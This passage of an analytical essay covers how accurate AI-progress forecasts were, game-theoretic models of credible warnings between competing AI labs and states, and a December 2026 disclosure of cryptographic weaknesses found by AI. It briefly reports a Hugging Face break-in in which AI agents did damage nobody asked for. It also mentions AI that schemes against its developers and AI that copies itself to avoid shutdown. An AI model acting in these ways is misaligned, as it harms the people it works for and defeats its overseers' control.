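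A better rule may be to discount towards the trend instead of towards the present. In the tournament, a formula that extended past trends did at least as well as the individual forecasters. AI scores have been rising so fast that "about the same as now" was a very poor starting point. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard questions from many fields, the best model scored 8% in early 2025. Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, scored 74.2% in November 2026.

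Todd says he made a subtler version of the error. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. This shrinkage was sensible given what he knew, but the faster trend continued. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

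The largest miss was in research mathematics. Todd reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize each. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted this in July 2025, and Marcus had called the prediction "pure fantasy".

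People who were more worried about AI did better on some of these questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the forecasts of 421 people, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that AI better than people at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on four of five tests. On FrontierMath, for example, they predicted 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. They underestimated the fifth, a hacking test, by 20 points, partly because many of them lowered their forecasts in the belief that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

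### Forecasts that came too early

People were right to discount some surprising forecasts. The AI Forecast Ledger grades well-known predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by August 2026 had come true. That prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, on which Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet against the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The four that failed were Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code.

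One in five sounds much worse than Todd's verdict that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, but the two differ mainly in how they score. The Ledger scores whether a prediction came true by its deadline, while Todd considers how late it was. He concludes that what company leaders promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. For example, the head of Anthropic's coding product said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Amodei's forecast about code therefore came true at his own company soon after the deadline, though not necessarily across the software industry. The Ledger's five predictions, chosen for being loud, are also too few to support a rate.

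Naam makes a stronger case for scepticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human. Estimates based on METR's tests imply that the best models can do tasks of several hours with an 80% success rate. But in data that OpenAI and Google published on real work inside their companies, the figures are about 16 minutes and 9 minutes. The estimates are 33 and 41 times as long.

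Part of that gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam's adjustments are also uncertain. But if he is roughly right, the sceptics who were wrong about test scores were closer to the truth about ordinary work, which is what matters for forecasts about jobs.

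### The revisions of November 2026

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own research and surpassing people by 2027, with human extinction as one of two possible endings. The group's dates have since moved in both directions:

- During 2025 its authors drifted towards later dates, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked with them.
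- In February 2026 they judged that progress was running at about two-thirds of the expected pace, which Observer says pushed the arrival of human-level AI to between 2029 and 2032.
- Within a few months Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains.
- On 10 November all the authors of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update* said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

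The forecasting group Sentinel made a similar change that month, moving its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

Marcus treated the first delay as a vindication. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, published in November 2025, he told readers that they could rest more easily and that human-level AI was not coming during Trump's second term. He may still be right, but he supported his claim by noting that even Kokotajlo agreed with him, and Kokotajlo no longer does.

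The AI Futures Project should have gained trust by moving its forecast to later dates. It wants companies to pause AI development, and the later dates gave its critics an easy argument against it. A group that only wanted to cause alarm would not have published them. But a forecast that moves by several years and back within 18 months has a large margin of error, so readers should give the latest date much less than full weight.

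The main evidence for the November change was METR's investigation of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks on it and found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. 80% of a 90% speed-up is 72%, or a factor of about 1.7, which is the factor Lifland and colleagues used. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had put the probability of a factor that high below 4%.

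The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending seems to explain much of the acceleration, though METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain much of it. He also complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He asks why people needed METR at all, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own pace for months.

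That is a fair question for anyone who had dismissed the companies' statements entirely. But people who had only discounted them had good reason to wait for an outsider's report, because a company preparing to sell shares gains from seeming to speed up. The report then gave them evidence that the company's own statements could not.

### From ability to harm

A good record on capability doesn't make somebody a good judge of danger. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, and the most accurate quarter of participants were no more or less worried than the rest. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later. These results mean that listeners can't yet use forecasting scores to choose between Hubinger and Huang, but they don't show that the worried are wrong.

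What faster progress does change is one factor in the risk:

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm | capability)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40% chance of superhuman AI by 2035, and a 5% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it came. The risk is then 2%, leaving out harm from less capable systems. If the events of 2026 raise the first figure to 80%, the risk doubles to 4%. However fast AI progresses, the risk can't pass 5% unless the listener also changes their view of what such AI would do.

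The Hugging Face incident raises the estimate of that second factor somewhat, because agents did damage that nobody had asked for. But the break-in was contained and far from a catastrophe, and companies may learn from it.

The record so far doesn't show whether warnings of extinction are accurate. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Four years without extinction fit both figures almost equally well. If an extinction warning came true, nobody would be left to record it. Such forecasts can therefore only be recorded as false alarms or as undecided, so a tally of past warnings will always make them look worse than they are.

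## How can a warning be made believable to a rival?

An AI company that finds a danger in its own systems may need its competitors to act too, because they are probably building something similar. But those competitors have the most reason to doubt the warning, since any that slows down loses ground to the company that issued it. States competing over AI are in much the same position.

### Two labs with private warning systems

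*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines two competing labs, each with its own private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

The paper calls its first result a hysteresis trap, after the physics term for a response that lags behind its cause. The labs fear losing their position in the race, so they set too high a threshold of risk for taking action. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce coordinated action.

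In an invented example, a lab loses 10 units by pausing for a safety project, and would lose 100 if the danger is real and nobody deals with it. A lab with no competitor should pause if it thinks the danger is more than 10% likely to be real. A lab with a competitor also loses 30 units by falling behind if it pauses alone, and it removes only half of the danger, because the other lab is building the same thing. It gives up 40 to avoid half of 100, so it should pause only if it thinks the danger is more than 80% likely. The threshold is the same if the other lab has already paused, because carrying on would then gain 30. If both labs think the danger is 50% likely, both carry on, although each would be better off if they both paused.

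In the example, each lab gains if the other pauses alone, so each has a motive to exaggerate the danger. The paper's second result is that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing evidence selectively to make its warning look more serious.

Suppose a test raises an alarm for 50% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If a lab runs two tests and both raise alarms, the likelihood ratio is 5 × 5, or 25. But if the lab runs 20 tests and shows its rival only two alarms, the ratio is about 1.6, because even a safe model would produce at least two alarms 61% of the time. A rival that doesn't know how many tests the lab ran has to allow for this, so it will discount even an honest lab's two alarms.

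According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. The rival would soon catch an exaggeration, so the warner has little to gain from one. This is a problem for a lab that is far ahead, which will probably see a new danger before anyone else can check it. By the time its rivals can check, they may be about to discover the danger anyway.

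The paper also assesses whether labs could manipulate today's early warning systems. It gives a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about AI that schemes against its developers.

The model leaves out some things that would help a warner. Real labs hire one another's staff, and METR has investigated both OpenAI's break-in and Anthropic's rate of progress, so competitors probably know more about each other than the model's two labs do. A government could also make both labs pause. But there are more than two real labs, and in the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab races harder as the number of labs grows.

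### Would a disaster persuade them?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a limited disaster, often called a warning shot, wouldn't slow a race unless it changed what the racers stand to gain or lose. Some people expect such a disaster to convince everyone at once.

In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy AI that matches people at every mental task. The AI has value V, is safe with probability π, and costs I to deploy. The player who comes second gets a share S of the value. If the AI is unsafe, each player loses D in a disaster.

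Payoff from deploying first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Payoff from coming second = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys first if the payoff from doing so is larger than the payoff from coming second. The difference between the two is (1 − 2S)πV − I, which doesn't depend on D, the harm from a disaster. Suppose V is 100, π is 50%, I is 10 and the loser gets nothing (S = 0). If D is 60, deploying first is worth 10 and coming second is worth −30. If D is 200, deploying first is worth −60 and coming second is worth −100. Each player prefers to go first by 40 in both cases, even though in the second case deployment leaves both worse off than if nobody had the technology.

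A warning can even speed up the race if each player thinks it is the more careful one. For example, if a player thinks it has a 60% chance of building safe AI and its rival has a 50% chance, its advantage from going first rises from 56 to 70 when the harm from a disaster rises from 60 to 200.

D drops out because Tan assumes that waiting does nothing to reduce the danger, since the rival deploys at once. In the earlier example, a pause by one side alone removed half the danger, so a strong enough warning could still work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise finds that, above some level of risk, pausing is a country's best reply even if its rival keeps racing. Tan's assumption is more plausible when the two are level, but it seems too strong for a leader that is a year ahead, because its pause would give everyone most of a year to work on safety.

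The Hugging Face break-in was a small warning shot, and so far the evidence fits Tan's view fairly well. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this and similar incidents led some technology and government leaders to renew calls for curbs. But on 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Because Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI planned to limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. A much worse incident might do more, although If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* argues that if people do stop in response to a disaster, it will probably be because they were already worried.

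### Commitments that cost something

A lab can reduce suspicion by giving up what it would gain from being believed. In the example with two labs, the motive to exaggerate is the 30 units a lab gains when its competitor pauses alone. If a lab binds itself to pause whenever the other does, that gain disappears, and a lab that didn't believe its own warning would lose 10 units and gain nothing. This commitment is less convincing from a lab that is ahead, because a joint pause protects its lead.

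A lab that pauses on its own shows that it is sincere but may achieve little else. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint doesn't slow the others, because each of them still gains as much from speeding up. With Gan's illustrative numbers, three racing labs get through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule on their research spending would stretch it to 69 months.

Tan suggests changing the payoffs directly. A company would deposit money in an account it can't touch, and lose it if it deployed AI without an independent safety certificate. In the example above, a company wants to deploy first as soon as the AI is worth more than 20 units. A deposit of 60 raises that threshold to 80. Closing the gap entirely would take a deposit of twice each player's loss from the disaster, which Tan accepts is impossible for a global catastrophe. Smaller deposits would still help, but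 no authority can enforce them on both the United States and China.

Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If the loser received a quarter of the value, the threshold would rise from 20 to 40, and if both received half, neither would gain by going first. Tan doesn't discuss it, but sharing should also make warnings more believable, because a company would gain less by tricking its rival into slowing down.

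### Publishing every result

A lab can address the suspicion of selective disclosure by announcing its tests before it runs them and promising to publish every result. Suppose it announces 20 of the tests described earlier. Ten alarms would be about 27,000 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, while two alarms would favor safety by about 1,600 to 1. These ratios assume that the tests are independent, and tests of a single model never quite are. But even much smaller ratios would be much stronger evidence than the ratio of 1.6 for two hand-picked alarms.

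The promise is worth much less if the lab can run other tests in secret first, so an outsider would need to hold the list and see enough of the lab's records to know the list is complete. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a signal that would be harder for one company to manipulate. It would go off when, for example, several labs each crossed a danger threshold they had declared beforehand, all within the same period.

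Labs also need a reason to make such a promise when the results could hurt them. Participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggested "safe harbour" rules, which would protect a developer that reports a risk before it has a fix. That seems sensible when the developer discovered the risk and reported it promptly, but a blanket protection would remove the liability that Tan wants to create.

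### Outside evaluators

When a rival can't check a warning itself, an outside evaluator can check it instead. This comes close to meeting the model's condition without giving the rival the evidence, but it only works if the rival trusts the evaluator. OpenAI might accept METR's word about Anthropic, but a Chinese lab has much less reason to.

Researchers are trying to reduce how much evaluators must be trusted. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). One method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the related goal of developing hardware that would let companies or states prove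 they are keeping a commitment without exposing their secrets. These are research priorities, so they won't help anyone who needs to prove a claim this winter.

Monitoring a rival can also backfire. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, quotes a model of two firms that can each stop racing. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which has proposed both evaluators and a coordinated slowdown.) When trust between the firms is very low, they race until disaster. At intermediate trust, faster monitoring can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait and see whether the other has stopped. Once monitoring is fast enough, stopping becomes safe again. Evaluators who report a year late might therefore achieve less than their access suggests.

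Evaluators can confirm what a model did in a test, as Anthropic and OpenAI did for each other, but they can't determine from access to a lab whether AI will kill everyone by 2036.

### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and agree in advance on what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

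The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift their views the most. Neither group moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to close only about 1 of the 20 percentage points between them.

Most of this gap between the sceptics and the concerned group can't come from suspicion about motives, because they were not companies fighting over a market. Even a fully trusted warner may fail to persuade. The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a median probability of 30% that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the concerned group giving 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon things would go wrong.

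The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unconvincing, but said that real demonstrations would shift their views, such as an evaluator finding that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. This is probably the project's most useful result for someone giving a warning. Rivals who can't agree on a probability may still agree on a test, and people find it much harder to dismiss the result of a test they helped to choose.

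### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

A warning in December combined several of these features. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

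On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and the companies had told the US government first. They withheld the methods and the exact dates, and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

The table uses guessed ratios to estimate how far each feature should move someone who initially thought it 10% likely that the labs had found a new and valid weakness in cryptography now in use.

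| Feature | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One lab's word | 2.6 | 22% |
| A rival lab reports the same kind of discovery | 1.5 | 30% |
| American and British agencies confirm it | 10 | 81% |
| The methods stay secret | about 1 | 81% |

The first ratio is the one suggested earlier for a company that says its product is alarmingly capable. If the second lab were fully independent, its warning would multiply the odds by another 2.6 and raise the listener's probability to 43%. But the labs wrote their statement together, and although they are rivals, both benefit if people think AI can do such things.

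Independent discovery would be much stronger evidence if both labs had found the same weakness, but the companies said only that they had separately found weaknesses. A match would also be a worse sign for security, since a third lab could probably find the same weakness.

The governments' confirmation matters most. Their agencies employ people who can judge the work, have seen material that the public hasn't, and would look foolish if the discovery turned out to be nothing. Britain's confirmation adds less than an independent one might, because the NCSC learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels. Both agencies also have an interest in the discovery being believed, because they want organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Whitehouse said the discovery should end any idea that the deadlines were optional.

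Some people have a better reason to distrust the NSA. Freedom Bunker's *It’s About Keeping It From You* (2026) describes how documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the agency had pushed a flawed random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, into a federal standard. Someone who puts only 60% trust in the agencies should give their confirmation a likelihood ratio of at most 2.5, which leaves that person 52% confident in the claim. But the New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked the labs to halt this research. If the agency only wanted to frighten people into changing their software, it would have had little reason to ask for that in private.

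Secrecy alone is almost no evidence of whether a danger is real, because a lab with nothing to show would withhold its method just as a lab with a dangerous discovery would. Anthropic's record makes it a little more likely that it withholds methods because they are dangerous, since it publishes results it considers harmless. In July it described attacks on HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

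Secrecy stops outsiders from judging how serious the weakness is. Days earlier, on 30 November, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on two of the post-quantum standards. Because it was public, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new body of outside experts that checks such results, could examine it and conclude that it had no practical effect. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the group, said that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Outsiders can't assess the secret discovery in this way. As Schneier (2026) points out in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, a result can be a bombshell for cryptographers and still be a long way from breaking real traffic.

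Governments and companies would want to prevent a panic, so they might well deny an immediate threat even if there were one, and their actions are more informative than their statements. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. thezvi notes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used method. The NCSC, however, kept its target of the end of 2030 for the most important systems. The weakness looks real, and its discoverers seem to expect it to matter within a few years, though moving early is a modest commitment because they had to move eventually.

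The two companies could let some members of the review group examine the method in confidence. This would make the warning more believable without publishing the method, because the public would have a judgement from people who neither sell AI nor work for the NSA.

### Warnings between states

States have fewer ways to check each other than companies do, and their warnings look even more like attempts to gain an advantage. *AI's greatest risk* (2025), by a Tsinghua University scholar, argues that countries now compete to define the risks of AI. It says that American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models makes American companies essential partners in controlling them, while China's talk of safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. This argument gives Chinese officials a reason to dismiss Amodei's warnings and American officials a reason to dismiss Chen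 Yixin's.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. But neither government had explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*.

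A direct channel between rival states could be useful for reporting accidents. When a state reports an accident with its own AI, the other side has good reason to believe it, because the admission goes against the state's own interest. A complaint about the other side's AI doesn't have that credibility. Unfortunately, governments are least willing to send the messages that are easiest to believe.

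In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a more ambitious arrangement, in which each country would declare any very large AI training run in advance and accept monitoring. This would be less demanding than a limit on AI, because both countries could continue development. Daley thinks it is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become lasting, since a country that expects to win has little reason to give warning. When asked in September about closer cooperation with China on AI, Trump said he didn't want it because the US was so far ahead.

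Even a warning that officials believe may not stop them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. If so, convincing both governments that Hubinger's 10% is right would not be enough to stop them.

### Evidence too dangerous to share

The evidence that would convince a rival may also help it do harm. The usual answer is to share general findings with everyone and details only with trusted technical bodies, as participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop recommended. This works within a country or among allies, and it is roughly how Britain learned of the cryptographic discovery. But a rival state would get only the general findings, even though it most needs convincing.

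Inspections have the same problem, because inspectors who can reassure a rival can also spy for it. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspecting. Daley expects AI to be harder still to inspect, because the same computers may serve business, research and the military, and better AI makes it easier to extract secrets from whatever data an inspector collects. A country that fears this reveals less, so its rival remains unsure and asks for more.

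Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides examine the sensitive material and publish only its conclusions and how uncertain they are. One precedent is the group of scientists who developed and tested methods for verifying the nuclear test ban, though their work took two decades.

Cryptography offers a neater solution in some cases, because a person can prove that they can break a code without explaining how. A Chinese university could generate a new key and publish the public half, and an American lab could reply with the secret half. Nobody would need to trust the lab or the NSA. Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, makes a related point about Anthropic's results from July. Anyone can check a full attack that runs in a few hours by seeing whether it recovers keys, but a method that only speeds up an existing attack takes expert scrutiny. The December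 weaknesses seem closer to the second kind, since the labs haven't cracked any encryption, according to an Axios report summarised by Freedom Bunker. The labs could still demonstrate the method on much smaller keys than those in use, but a sceptic could fairly doubt that it would work on full-sized ones.
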